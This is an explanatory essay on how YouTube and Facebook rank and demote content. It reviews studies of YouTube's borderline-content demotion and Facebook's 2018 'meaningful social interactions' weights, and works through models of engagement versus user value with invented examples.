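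Mozilla concluded that "the algorithm is the problem", partly because YouTube had recommended 71% of the reported videos. But Mozilla also cites YouTube's statement that recommendations produce 70% of watch time, so 71% is about what we would expect if recommended videos were no worse than others. The rate of reports is a better comparison. Volunteers reported 13.9 of every 10,000 videos they reached through recommendations and 9.6 of every 10,000 they reached by searching. Some difference is unsurprising, since people who search have already said what they want.

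The volunteers had also chosen to install a tool for reporting bad videos, and Mozilla let them decide what counted as a regret. Mozilla had been campaigning against YouTube's secrecy since 2019. Research assistants judged that only about 12% of the reported videos should have been kept off YouTube or out of its recommendations. The study is therefore good evidence that recommendations sometimes led people to disturbing videos, but not of how often this happens to users in general.

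Mozilla found 17.5 reports per 10,000 videos in countries where English is not the main language, compared with 11.0 where it is. Uneven demotion may partly explain the difference, since YouTube introduced it in the United States first and a classifier needs examples in each language it covers. People in different countries may also differ in how readily they report videos.

*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022) supports firmer conclusions because a polling company supplied its participants, 1,181 Americans weighted to resemble the adult population. From July to December 2020, a browser extension recorded the videos they watched and the recommendations YouTube showed them. Chen and colleagues used experts' lists to identify 290 extremist channels and 322 "alternative" ones, which present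 discredited views as unfairly marginalised. The alternative list is broad enough to include Joe Rogan's channel, which accounted for more than a fifth of the time participants spent on alternative channels.

About 15% of participants watched anything from an alternative channel, and 6% watched anything from an extremist one. Only 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels. Viewers were seldom new to the material, since 93% of views of alternative channels came from people who subscribed to at least one such channel, and the figure for extremist channels was 85%. About half of the views followed a visit to another website.

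Chen and colleagues also looked for "rabbit holes", in which YouTube leads people to more extreme material than they sought. They counted a case only if someone followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video, the video's channel was of a more extreme type than the previous one, and the person was not subscribed to that channel or any other of its type. This happened in 0.01% of video visits, but 3% of participants experienced it at least once. The same share of YouTube's American users would be several million people.

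These results fit the design of the 2019 demotion, which exempts subscribers, but they don't show how people came to subscribe. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* points out that recommendations may have introduced subscribers to these channels, possibly before 2019.

### Recommendations compared with people's own choices

A person's viewing history reflects both what they want and what the platform offers. To separate the two, *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024) used programs that imitated real users. For each of 125 people, four programs logged in to YouTube and watched the same 60 videos that the person had watched, so YouTube had the same information about all four. One program then watched the person's next 60 videos. The other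 three followed recommendations instead: one always took the top video beside the player, one a random video from that list, and one a random video from the home page.

The programs that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the person had. The difference was small for people who watched mostly centrist videos and largest for those who watched the most far-right ones. In a second experiment, programs with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations beside the player almost disappeared within 30 to 40 videos, but a few remained on the home page after 90.

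This is strong evidence that YouTube's recommendations were not, on average, leading partisan viewers to more politically extreme videos. It is much weaker evidence about false or harmful videos, because Hosseinmardi and colleagues scored each channel by its political leaning, and a video about a fake arthritis cure may not have a political leaning.

Other studies since 2019 show that recommendations follow people's existing leanings, even if they don't push much beyond them. Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues ran 100,000 automated accounts for *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*. On a scale from −1 (very left) to +1 (very right), the average slant of videos recommended to the most right-wing accounts rose only from 0.77 to 0.79 as the accounts followed successive recommendations. Bisbee, Brown and colleagues studied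 361 real users in late 2020 and found that YouTube was more likely to recommend videos about the legitimacy of the American presidential election to people who already doubted it. Someone inclined to believe a false claim is also more likely to be satisfied by a video repeating it.

YouTube cites recent research as evidence that it does not steer people towards extreme content. That is a fair reading of the system since 2019, but the research gives no reason to think the demotion was unnecessary. If the demotion works, later studies should find few people being led to such videos. Hosseinmardi and colleagues note that nobody outside the company can recreate the earlier system for comparison.

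### Whose judgement should count?

One objection to demotion is that it replaces the user's judgement with the platform's. Most of D's viewers would give it four or five stars, and borderline content by definition breaks no rule. YouTube says it doesn't remove such videos because misinformation changes quickly, often lacks a clear consensus, and can depend on a person's perspective and background. Its evaluators face the same difficulties when they decide what to demote. FIRE, an American free-speech group, argues that platforms should moderate political speech by narrow, well-defined rules that they can enforce consistently, a standard that "insensitive or intolerant" hardly meets.

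Mistakes are also likely when borderline content is rare. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 videos are borderline, and a classifier catches 90 of them while wrongly marking 1% of the rest. It would demote 90 borderline videos and 99 that are not borderline. Human reviewers make mistakes too: Zuckerberg admitted in his 2018 note that Facebook's reviewers made the wrong decision in more than one case in ten, depending on the type of content.

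YouTube replies that most viewers don't want borderline recommendations and that many find them upsetting, but this doesn't answer the objection. A ranking that predicted satisfaction well would already keep these videos away from people who dislike them, so demoting them for everyone mainly affects the people who like them.

A better reply is that a platform has to put something at the top of the feed, and declining to recommend a video is much milder than removing it. Under the 2019 policy, someone who searches for a flat-Earth video or subscribes to a flat-Earth channel can still get it, so YouTube overrides its guess about what people want more than it overrides their requests. In D's case, the high ratings also rest on a mistake. A viewer with arthritis gives the video five stars because they think the cure works, and would probably not want the recommendation if they knew it didn't.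 And if a false claim concerns a contagious disease, people who never saw the video may also suffer.

This reply is convincing for claims that a doctor can check. It is much weaker for a suggestive photo or a crude joke, where the viewer isn't mistaken about anything. Letting people choose makes more sense for such content. Zuckerberg proposed in 2018 that demotion be on by default and that people could turn it off. Meta now has a control called "Reduce" that lets users adjust how strongly Facebook demotes problematic or low-quality content. Such a control does little about false health claims, because the people who believe them have the most reason to weaken the demotion.

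### What do Meta and YouTube still demote?

Meta first published a list of Facebook's demotions in September 2021, in *Sharing Our Content Distribution Guidelines* (2021), and has since dropped many of them. According to the change log in its *Content Distribution Guidelines*, Meta stopped demoting borderline vaccine content in June 2023. That October it removed the general guideline on borderline content, because it had started handling such content through personalised ranking.

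In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end fact-checking in the United States and drop most demotions of posts that its systems only suspected of breaking the rules. Fact-checks had affected ranking as well as labels. The employee who sent Zuckerberg's note to the Dutch group in 2020 listed fact-checked material among the content Facebook demoted. Meta's *Our Approach to Political Content* says that the company will now treat political posts more like other posts and may recommend them from accounts that people don't follow. In July 2025 Meta removed fourteen more guidelines, including those on sensationalist health content, unoriginal news articles and posts by people who repeatedly break its rules.

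Meta still demotes some content. Its *Content Likely Violating our Community Standards* covers posts that its systems predict probably break a rule, but that nobody has confirmed as violations, in areas such as hate speech, incitement, bullying, graphic violence, scams and terrorism. The change log does not list the clickbait guideline as removed. Meta's *Types of Content We Demote* says that Facebook makes borderline posts less visible to "those who prefer not to see it". These include sexually suggestive photos, gory images and speech that is nearly hate speech.

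Personalised demotion largely answers the objection about replacing users' judgement, but it gives up much of Zuckerberg's 2018 remedy. He wanted creators to lose reach whenever they came close to the line, whereas under personalised demotion they lose it only among people who dislike what they post. The approach also depends heavily on how Facebook works out who dislikes a post. If it relies mainly on engagement, people who click on provocative posts and later regret it will look like people who want more of them.

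According to its public explanations, YouTube has kept the broader approach of demoting any video that its classifier marks as borderline. If the classifier recognised D as harmful misinformation, YouTube would rank it lower even for people likely to give it five stars. On Facebook, if D broke no rule, the guideline on sensationalist health content would no longer apply to it, and personalised ranking would tend to show it to the people most likely to believe it.

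## What happened when Facebook rewarded comments and reshares?

In January 2018, ten months before Zuckerberg warned that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking its rules, Facebook changed its main feed to put more weight on comments and reshares. It began ranking posts by "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), a measure that gives points for each kind of response to a post. Mosseri, who ran the feed at the time, announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018) that Facebook would predict which posts people might want to discuss with their friends and show those higher. He said that friends and family would take priority over publishers and businesses, whose reach and video watch time might fall.

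### Why did Facebook turn away from time spent?

A month earlier, in *Hard Questions*, Ginsberg and Burke (2017) had set out Facebook's case that minutes are a poor measure of what people get from the site. They distinguished passive use, such as scrolling through posts, from active use, such as exchanging messages and comments. In one experiment, researchers had some University of Michigan students read Facebook for ten minutes and others post or talk to friends there. The readers were in a worse mood at the end of the day. In a study by Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University, people who exchanged more messages and comments said they had become less lonely and depressed and felt better supported.

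This is a reasonable argument against ranking by minutes, but a weaker one for rewarding comments in general. In the Carnegie Mellon study, people benefited more when they talked with close friends, and broadcasting status updates was not enough to help. The study was also not an experiment, so some people may have written more because they already felt better. Ginsberg and Burke also cited research in which people who liked twice as many posts as average reported worse mental health, yet likes earn points under MSI.

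Facebook also had a commercial reason to act. In *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, an October 2021 CNN report, Metz wrote that people were commenting, liking and resharing less in late 2017. Metz drew on internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, had disclosed to Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission. In public, the company presented the change as a sacrifice. Mosseri told CNN that Facebook was "slightly overvaluing how much time people spend on our platform", and the radio station WBGO (2018) reported that Zuckerberg expected the change to reduce that time.

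### How many points was a comment worth?

Facebook put together the first version of MSI in just over a month. The company surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about the feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. Respondents cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction. Many placed little value on having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as an exchange between the sharer and the sharer's own friends.

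The company also drew on experiments in which it had given some people's posts slightly more likes or comments. It used the results to predict how many more original posts people would write in response to each kind of feedback. The weights therefore depended partly on what keeps people posting. A comment that encourages its recipient to post again is useful to Facebook even if the post that received the comment was worth nothing to its readers. Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society noted that the document describing this work didn't mention asking people about the content of posts.

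At launch, a like earned 1 point, while a reaction such as "love" or "angry" and a reshare without added text each earned 5. A "significant" comment, message or reshare, meaning one with at least five different tokens (roughly, words), earned 30. A message or reshare also qualified as significant if it included a photo or video. Facebook could then multiply the total by 0.5 if the people interacting were members of the same group, or by 0.3 if they were strangers.

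Metz gives 15 points for an RSVP to an event. The Wall Street Journal's version of the weights, quoted in *What the Facebook Papers Taught Us About Affect and Design*, gives 30 for an RSVP and 5 for a reply to an invitation. The two versions otherwise agree.

The system ranks posts before anyone responds to them, so it has to multiply these points by predicted actions, as X's formula does. The table applies the launch weights to two invented posts: a friend's wedding photos and an attack on a politician by a Page the viewer follows. The last two columns give the predicted actions per 1,000 showings.

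| Action | Points each | Friend's wedding photos | Page's attack on a politician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 120 | 30 |
| Angry reaction | 5 | 0 | 50 |
| Other reaction | 5 | 20 | 10 |
| Reshare without text | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Significant comment | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Significant reshare | 30 | 0 | 10 |
| **Total points** | | **520** | **1,930** |
| **After the discount for strangers** | | **520** | **579** |

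The attack ranks first even if all its interactions are between strangers and so lose 70% of their value. Comments contribute 360 of the attack's 579 points, and angry reactions only 75. The five-token rule also puts the photos at a disadvantage, because a one-word "Congratulations!" is too short to count as significant, while an insult under the attack may be long enough.

Facebook also gave posts credit for "downstream MSI", the interaction it expected them to produce as people passed them on. In simplified form:

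score = expected points from this viewer + expected points from people who see the viewer's reshare

Suppose each reshare of the attack leads to another 20 points. Its viewers are mostly the resharer's friends, so we can leave out the discount for strangers. Thirty reshares then add 600 points, which brings the attack to 1,179, more than twice the score of the photos. The downstream term rewards exchanges between sharers and their friends, which people in Facebook's survey had said meant little to the original poster. It also weakens the preference for friends over publishers, since a publisher's post can get full points once a friend has reshared it.

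### What did the new ranking favour?

Facebook staff soon thought that rewarding comments and reshares favoured divisive material. According to Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*, a team of data scientists wrote that the approach was having "unhealthy side effects" on political and news content. In one example, BuzzFeed's article "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" drew tens of thousands of comments and shares, while its pieces on self-care and animals drew fewer. CJR (2021), summarising the Journal's investigation, reported that Facebook's researchers also said the changes were making the feed "an angrier place".

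In November 2018 a Facebook researcher found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the posts containing them had more negative comments. The same was true of 13 other popular publishers and domains. The researcher warned that some publishers would "take the path that maximizes profits at the expense of their audience's wellbeing". The analysis shows that negative comments and clicks were correlated, but not that Facebook's meaningful social interactions (MSI) ranking caused either, because a provocative article can attract both under any ranking.

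Several European political parties told Facebook that engagement with their positive and policy posts had fallen dramatically since 2018, and that they were publishing far more negative material as a result. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from 50% to 80%. Parties in Spain described themselves as "trapped in an inescapable cycle of negative campaigning".

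The parties' complaint is plausible, partly because some of those that had become more negative were worried about the effect on democracy. But these are their own explanations, and blaming Facebook is a convenient excuse for negative campaigning. Holdouts tend to miss the kind of adaptation the parties describe, because a party publishes the same posts for everyone, including users in the holdout group.

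Evidence from the United States is more tentative. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* describes a study of local party pages. In the first half of 2019, Republican parties' posts got twice as many total shares as Democratic parties' posts, although the Democrats posted more often. The researchers found this increase only on Facebook, which makes it less likely that a general rise in Republican enthusiasm was the cause. But the shift came towards the end of 2018, almost a year after Facebook announced MSI and around the time of the midterm elections. The researchers said only that it "seems possible" the algorithm was responsible.

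Facebook replied that it had made the change to encourage conversations between family and friends, and that such engagement is better for people's well-being than the alternative. It also cited research showing that partisan divisions had been growing since long before social media. "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No," a spokesperson told Fox Business. The data scientists had made a much narrower claim, that the ranking had worsened political and news content on Facebook. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, came closer to addressing that claim, saying that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation and that Facebook had a team to find and reduce such problems.

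A spokeswoman also told CNN that MSI was not a "sea change", because Facebook had already used likes, comments and shares in its ranking. If so, some of the anger in the feed must predate 2018. But this is a weak answer to the parties, who described a change they had noticed after MSI arrived.

### Were people better off?

Metz describes an internal research note from November 2019 that credited MSI with increasing social interactions, daily users, revenue and the time people spent looking at their feeds during 2018. Zuckerberg had forecast that people would spend less time on Facebook, and total time could still have fallen if the note compared people with and without MSI.

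The benefits were uneven and faded. In April 2018 Facebook found that optimising for meaningful social interactions (MSI) was reducing the number of daily Android users in India, and by the end of September it was combining MSI with more video in 11 countries. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that optimising for MSI no longer increased sessions.

The effects on users' own assessments were small. In a 2018 holdout that Cunningham and colleagues cite, MSI increased the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. If that is a relative increase, 1,000 such people would have become 1,005. Other large surveys measured satisfaction with the feed, its relevance, and whether it showed people important to the user, and found effects that were barely significant or not significant.

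Facebook also surveyed 100,000 people to compare users who had the MSI changes with a six-month holdout group, and found no difference in general well-being, even though improving well-being was the company's public reason for the changes. If half of those surveyed were in each group, the survey could have reliably detected a difference of about 0.02 standard deviations, which is tiny. So MSI probably had little effect, good or bad, on the average user's well-being over six months.

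The original research could still be right. Messages between close friends may well be good for people, but MSI also gave points for strangers arguing under a news story. An average can also hide a benefit to people who heard more from their friends and harm to others who saw more arguments.

### How did Facebook repair the formula?

The best-known fix concerned the angry reaction. Like other reactions, it is ambiguous, because someone who uses it may be angry at the post or may share its author's anger at something else. The meaning of a reaction also varies between countries. In December 2019, a Facebook employee wrote that people in Myanmar took a "haha" on a serious post as an insult.

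Early on, one Facebook employee asked whether weighting reactions five times as heavily as likes would fill the feed with more controversial than agreeable content. In 2019, the company's data scientists confirmed that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to include misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news, according to Nieman Lab's summary of Washington Post reporting.

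Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that the Post made it sound as if Facebook had singled out anger, when Facebook had given all the new reactions the same extra weight. This is a fair correction about Facebook's intentions, but it doesn't change the invented attack's score. Its 50 angry reactions still earn 250 points before the discount, however many points "love" is worth.

Facebook first cut the angry reaction to 1.5 points, then planned to cut it to zero around 1 October 2020. Staff had also considered 0.5, and asked the communications department which number would be easier to defend in public. After the cut to zero, Facebook's data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, while their activity on Facebook did not change. Facebook planned to stop counting deleted and single-character comments at about the same time,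 so the cut may not explain all of the improvement.

A post that makes people angry can still do well after angry reactions stop earning points, because anger can also lead people to reshare it. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study of Mexican front-page news on Facebook in which a large increase in angry reactions went with 21% more reshares, a stronger association than for "sad", "love" or "wow".

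Facebook dealt with comments and reshares separately, and only for some subjects. In 2020 it announced that it would replace the downstream prediction for civic (political) and health posts, according to a document listed in Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin's *Here’s What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*. In 2021 it stopped ranking civic posts higher when it expected people to comment on or share them. The table applies these changes in turn to the invented posts, assuming that Facebook recognises the attack as civic and that the other predictions stay the same.

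| Formula | Friend's wedding photos | Page's attack on a politician |
|---|---|---|
| Launch weights, with downstream points | 520 | 1,179 |
| Angry reaction cut to 1.5 | 520 | 1,127 |
| Angry reaction cut to 0 | 520 | 1,104 |
| Downstream points also removed | 520 | 504 |
| Comment and reshare points also removed | 520 | 24 |

In this example, the change to the angry reaction removes only 6% of the attack's score. The photos don't move ahead of the attack until the downstream points are removed, and removing the points for comments and reshares leaves the attack with almost no points. The proportions on Facebook would have varied from post to post, but a 30-point comment will usually matter more than a 5-point reaction.

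The later fixes apply only to posts that a classifier recognises as civic or health-related. Facebook considered removing the downstream prediction from all posts because its civic classifier missed much of the relevant content in many countries the company considered at risk. But a broad rule would also lower the scores of posts such as requests for advice from friends, which people pass on to someone who can help.

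Extreme scores also made Facebook's demotions less effective. Facebook could halve the score of a post that its systems considered bad, which pushed most such posts well down the feed. But a few posts had scores as high as a billion, and half a billion was still enough to put them at the top. A demotion that multiplies the score by a fixed fraction works only if the formula keeps scores closer together than this.

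Zuckerberg reportedly resisted some changes that data scientists proposed. By June 2026, Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* listed a wider mix of predictions for posts from accounts people follow, including whether a user will scroll past a post, click "Show more", or stay on a linked website. It also listed whether the user has a strong intent to engage with a particular connection, which comes nearer to measuring the close relationships in the 2017 research than a count of comments does.

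### Posts that users called bad for the world

In 2020 Facebook also asked people, "Is this kind of post good for the world?" The answers can reveal harm that a satisfaction survey misses, because someone may enjoy an attack on a politician they dislike and still admit that such posts do no good. The question would be less useful for D, the false health video, because its viewers would probably call it good for the world.

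An internal Facebook document described this question as support for models that would demote unwanted content, and former employees have claimed that the company chose the wording because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation. Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a controversial demotion. If Facebook did this, users' answers are weaker independent evidence that they wanted the demotion.

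Facebook tested a model called "P(Bad for the World)", which predicted the probability that users would describe a post as bad for the world, and demoted posts with high predictions. It shared the results internally in November 2020. Gizmodo, summarising a New York Times report, wrote that the stricter version reduced both the number of sessions and the time people spent on Facebook. The company then released a weaker version that reduced both measures less.

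Input, which drew on the same report, presented this as one of several effective tools that Facebook weakened, dropped or used only temporarily. After the American presidential election that month, for instance, Facebook gave more weight to its internal quality scores for news publishers. Employees asked to keep the change, but Guy Rosen, who led the company's work on harmful content, told the Times that Facebook had never planned to make it permanent.

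The test is good evidence that, to get more visits, Facebook was willing to show people more posts they would probably call bad for the world. It is much less convincing as evidence that the weaker demotion left people better off. Session counts don't show why people visited less under the stronger demotion, and some may have done so because the feed had lost things they enjoyed, others because fewer arguments were drawing them back.

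## When does more engagement mean more value to the user?

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) use a mathematical model to separate the time people value on a platform from the time they spend there against their better judgement. They deliberately left out advertising revenue. The platform's only goal in the model is to make its users happy, but it can still serve them badly because it is designed on the assumption that people watch what they want to watch.

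"The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want" compares a platform that optimizes for engagement to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing a guest finish it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have been hoping someone would take the bowl away.

### Two selves in one session

In the model, a user watches items one after another, and two parts of the same person decide whether to continue. The reflective self considers what the time is worth. The impulsive self reacts only to the item just watched. The result depends on four numbers:

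- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- W is what the user would have gained by spending the same time on something else.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self is still interested. Kleinberg and colleagues say that q determines the content's "span".
- p is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self, which makes the user go straight on to the next one without considering whether to leave. This is the content's "moreishness".

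A session has two phases. In the first, the reflective self is still interested. The user always watches the first item, watches a second with probability q, a third with probability q², and so on. The average number of items is 1 + q + q² + … = 1/(1 − q). With each item, the user gains v and gives up W.

The second phase begins when the reflective self has had enough. The user would now like to leave, but gets the chance only when an item fails to appeal to the impulsive self. There is one extra item with probability p, a second with probability p², and so on, which makes p/(1 − p) extra items on average. These bring no value and still cost W each. Adding the two phases gives

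session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app. It knows the average utility of a visit and stays away if that average is negative.

Suppose q = 0.9, v = 1.5 and W = 1, and the platform can change only how moreish its content is:

| Moreishness p | Items the user wanted | Extra items | Session length | Utility |
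|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| Above 5/6 | – | – | 0 (user stays away) | 0 |

Each extra item lengthens the session by one item and lowers the user's utility by one unit. If a platform tried increasingly moreish content, sessions would grow steadily longer until the user suddenly quit.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that sessions are longest exactly when the user gains nothing from them, for any values of q, v and W with v greater than W. As long as a visit is worth something to the user, the platform can make its content slightly more moreish and lengthen the session without losing them, but it can go no further once the visit is worth nothing.

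### Why session data cannot tell the difference

The platform could also have reached a session length of 15 by improving its content. If p is 0 and q rises from 0.9 to 14/15, the user wants 15 items, watches 15, and gets a utility of 7.5. The platform records the same average length as it did when the utility was 0.

More detailed records of session length would not help. Swapping p and q leaves the average unchanged, and in fact leaves the whole distribution unchanged, so the same share of sessions would last five items, or 20, or 50. Here are two invented services with v = 3 and W = 1:

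| | Span q | Moreishness p | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First service | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 | 16 |
| Second service | 0.8 | 0.9 | 14 | 1 |

To tell them apart, a platform needs information from outside the session. It could ask people how much they had wanted to watch. On average, users of the first service would say 10 items and users of the second would say 5, though both watched 14. It could also survey people after sessions of different lengths. Average satisfaction would rise with session length on the first service, but on the second it would eventually fall as sessions got longer, because very long sessions there are more likely to be driven by the impulsive self.

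Another clue is how many people stay away. If the users in the first table had different alternatives, with W spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, everyone would visit and watch 10 items when p is 0. When p is 0.8, only the 57% with the least attractive alternatives would visit, and they would watch 14 items each. Sessions would be 40% longer, but total viewing would be 20% lower. A team that looked only at sessions would release the change because it would miss the users who stayed away.

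Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, object that the model treats visiting as all or nothing. In their version, both useful and moreish sessions make a user more likely to return, but the effect of a useful session lasts much longer. They separated the two effects in simulated data, but their model leaves out long-term addiction.

### When some moreishness helps

A gripping documentary may be both harder to stop watching and more worthwhile than a dull one. To represent this, let v start at 1.2 and rise by 0.4 as p goes from 0 to 1, with q = 0.9 and W = 1 as before. The utility is then

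10 × (0.2 + 0.4p) − p/(1 − p) = 2 + 4p − p/(1 − p)

| Moreishness p | Value per item v | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 10 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 1.3 | 10.3 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 11 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 13 | 2 |
| 0.843 | 1.54 | 15.4 | 0 |

Up to p = 0.5, engagement and utility rise together. Beyond that, the extra items lower utility by more than the better content raises it, and past 0.75 the user is worse off than with no moreishness at all. Engagement keeps rising until p is about 0.84, where utility is again zero. A platform that started at the top of this table and checked its first few changes against a survey would find that longer sessions meant happier users. It might then stop checking and keep lengthening sessions past the point where doing so makes users worse off.

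Showing more thumbnails involves a similar trade-off. It gives the reflective self a better choice, but also makes it more likely that at least one thumbnail appeals to the impulsive self. If each thumbnail independently has a 10% chance of appealing to the impulsive self, the chance that at least one of ten does is 65%. Kleinberg and colleagues find that maximising engagement usually means showing more options than is best for the user, though they also construct a case where it means showing fewer.

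Competition from other apps is another reason not to remove temptation altogether. In Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck's *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024), people choose by a weighted mix of an option's "enrichment", which is what they really want from it, and its temptation. Suppose the weights are equal, and a platform recommends a documentary with an enrichment of 10 and a temptation of 2, which averages 6. The user could instead scroll through another app, with an enrichment of 1 and a temptation of 12, which averages 6.5. The user scrolls and gets an enrichment of 1. If the platform had recommended a good thriller, with an enrichment of 6 and a temptation of 8, the average would have been 7, and the user would have watched it and got an enrichment of 6.

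But if the alternative were studying for an exam, with an enrichment of 11 and no temptation, both the thriller and the documentary would draw the user away from something better, so the platform would do best to recommend nothing. Whether a recommendation is good therefore depends on what else the user could be doing, which a platform seldom knows.

### When can a platform rely on engagement?

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the most engaging content differs from the best content for the user, the engaging content must either be more moreish or have a longer span but less value per item. The second case can occur even when the user has perfect self-control. For example, with p = 0 and W = 1, a user watches 2 items of a concise repair tutorial with v = 3 and q = 0.5, for a utility of 4. The same user watches 10 items of a drawn-out series with v = 1.3 and q = 0.9, for a utility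 of 3. Ranking by engagement picks the series, although the tutorial gives the user more utility.

Conversely, engagement is a good guide if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value. If moreishness (p) never exceeds 0.1, value (v) stays within 0.05 of 1.5, and the best sessions last 10 items, the proof limits the user's loss to at most about 1.2, out of a utility of roughly 5. Most of that loss comes from the small differences in value, which add up over a session. A site devoted to one kind of lecture might meet these conditions, but YouTube almost certainly doesn't, because it mixes tutorials, dramas and many other kinds of video.

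### Quality and gaming

So far the platform has been choosing from content that already exists. In Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier's *Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024), creators decide what to make, knowing that the platform ranks by engagement. They can put effort into quality, which raises engagement and benefits the user, or into gaming, which raises engagement and harms the user. In one version of the game, quality means more span and gaming means more moreishness. A simpler version uses three formulas:

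engagement = x + y

cost to the creator = x + γy

value to the user = a + x − y/t

Here x is the amount of quality, y is the amount of gaming, and t is the user's tolerance for gaming. A unit of gaming costs γ times as much as a unit of quality, and γ is less than 1, so gaming is the cheaper way to get engagement. The constant a is the value of an item that took no effort, compared with whatever else the user could do. The platform shows the most engaging item whose value to the user is at least zero. That item's creator earns 1, and the others earn nothing but still bear their costs.

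Suppose a = 0 and t = 1, so the user accepts an item only if it has at least as much quality as gaming. Because gaming takes less effort than quality, each creator adds as much of it as the user will tolerate. An item with 0.2 units of quality gets 0.2 of gaming, and one with 0.6 gets 0.6. Quality and gaming are positively correlated because a better video can carry a more sensational title before people refuse to watch it. Every item has zero value to the user, as it did when a platform maximised moreishness, but here competition between creators is the cause.

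Immorlica and colleagues looked for this correlation in a survey in which 1,730 Twitter users assessed posts from their own feeds. They measured gaming by the anger a reader saw in a post and quality by the post's number of likes. In the engagement-ranked feed, the correlation was 0.13 across all posts, 0.09 among political posts and 0.05 among other posts. This is weak support for the theory. Likes are themselves a form of engagement, so the figures could simply mean that angry posts attract more likes.

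### Can making gaming costlier lower quality?

With two creators and the same values of a and t, an item with quality x costs (1 + γ)x, counting the gaming that goes with it. Neither creator can settle on a fixed level of effort, because the other would do slightly more and win. In equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing plans, each chooses x at random, with every level between 0 and 1/(1 + γ) equally likely. The chance of winning with quality x is then (1 + γ)x, which exactly equals the cost, so no level is more profitable than another. The platform shows the better of the two items, which on average lies two thirds of the way up the range:

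average quality watched = 2/(3(1 + γ))

| Cost of gaming γ | Average quality watched |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 |

Quality falls as gaming requires more effort. Winning is worth only 1, so no creator will put in more effort than that, and the more of it goes to gaming, the less remains for quality. If the platform could observe quality and rank by it alone, average quality would be 0.67, which engagement ranking matches only when gaming requires no effort.

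Immorlica and colleagues conclude that a platform may improve quality by publishing its ranking formula, as X has done, because creators would waste less effort working out how to game it. This conclusion depends heavily on two assumptions.

This result depends partly on gaming taking less effort than quality, meaning that γ stays below 1. If γ rose above 1, creators would stop gaming and average quality would return to 0.67. A platform can get the same result by giving less credit for the engagement that gaming produces. If γ is 0.1 and the platform halves that credit, gaming still earns five times as much credit per unit of effort as quality does, so creators change nothing. They stop gaming only if the platform cuts the credit to less than a tenth of its original level. Weak measures against gaming can therefore be useless or harmful in this model, while strong ones work. Similarly, Facebook's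 demotion of borderline posts had to outweigh the extra engagement those posts attracted.

The other assumption is that users can see how much gaming an item contains and refuse it. With a misleading thumbnail, they find out only after clicking. If users accepted whatever they were shown, creators would put all their effort into gaming, so making gaming harder could not lower quality any further. Immorlica and colleagues treat refusing clickbait as quitting the platform. But one misleading video will rarely make someone quit, and if it does, every creator loses that user, not only the one responsible.

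### Can engagement ranking do worse than random?

Engagement ranking does worse than random recommendations in this game if all users have the same tolerance and effortless items are already worth watching. With a = 1 and t = 1, the user gets a value of 1 from random recommendations, because effort doesn't improve a creator's chance of being shown and so creators make no effort of either kind. Under engagement ranking, if gaming is free, creators add it until the item is worth nothing to the user. If gaming costs 0.1 per unit, the user gets about 0.003.

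If effortless items are worth nothing or less, the user gets zero under both systems. When users differ in tolerance, either system can give them more value. Large differences in tolerance can also hurt the platform, because each creator then aims at one group, has fewer users to win, and invests less in quality. With enough groups, ranking by engagement can produce less total engagement than ranking by quality.

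In the game, the response of creators can cancel the whole benefit of a ranking, even one that picks perfectly from the videos available on any given day. This doesn't mean that YouTube's users would be better off with random videos. All users in the game agree about what quality is, so the platform has no tastes to match, and matching is most of what a real recommender system does. A random feed would rarely show a plumbing tutorial to someone with a dripping tap. A random upload is also probably worth less to the user than whatever else they could be doing, which would make its net value negative.

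### Do users behave as the model assumes?

The two-selves model treats items as independent, so a moreish item is no more likely after another moreish one. Real feeds tend to cluster similar items, which can change the results a lot. Suppose half of a platform's items have p = 0.5 and half have p = 0.9. If the platform mixes them evenly, p is effectively 0.7 and the user watches 2.3 extra items per session. If it fills half of its sessions with one kind and half with the other, the user watches 1 extra item in some sessions and 9 in the rest, an average of 5. With the values in the first table, clustering cuts the utility from 2.7 to 0.

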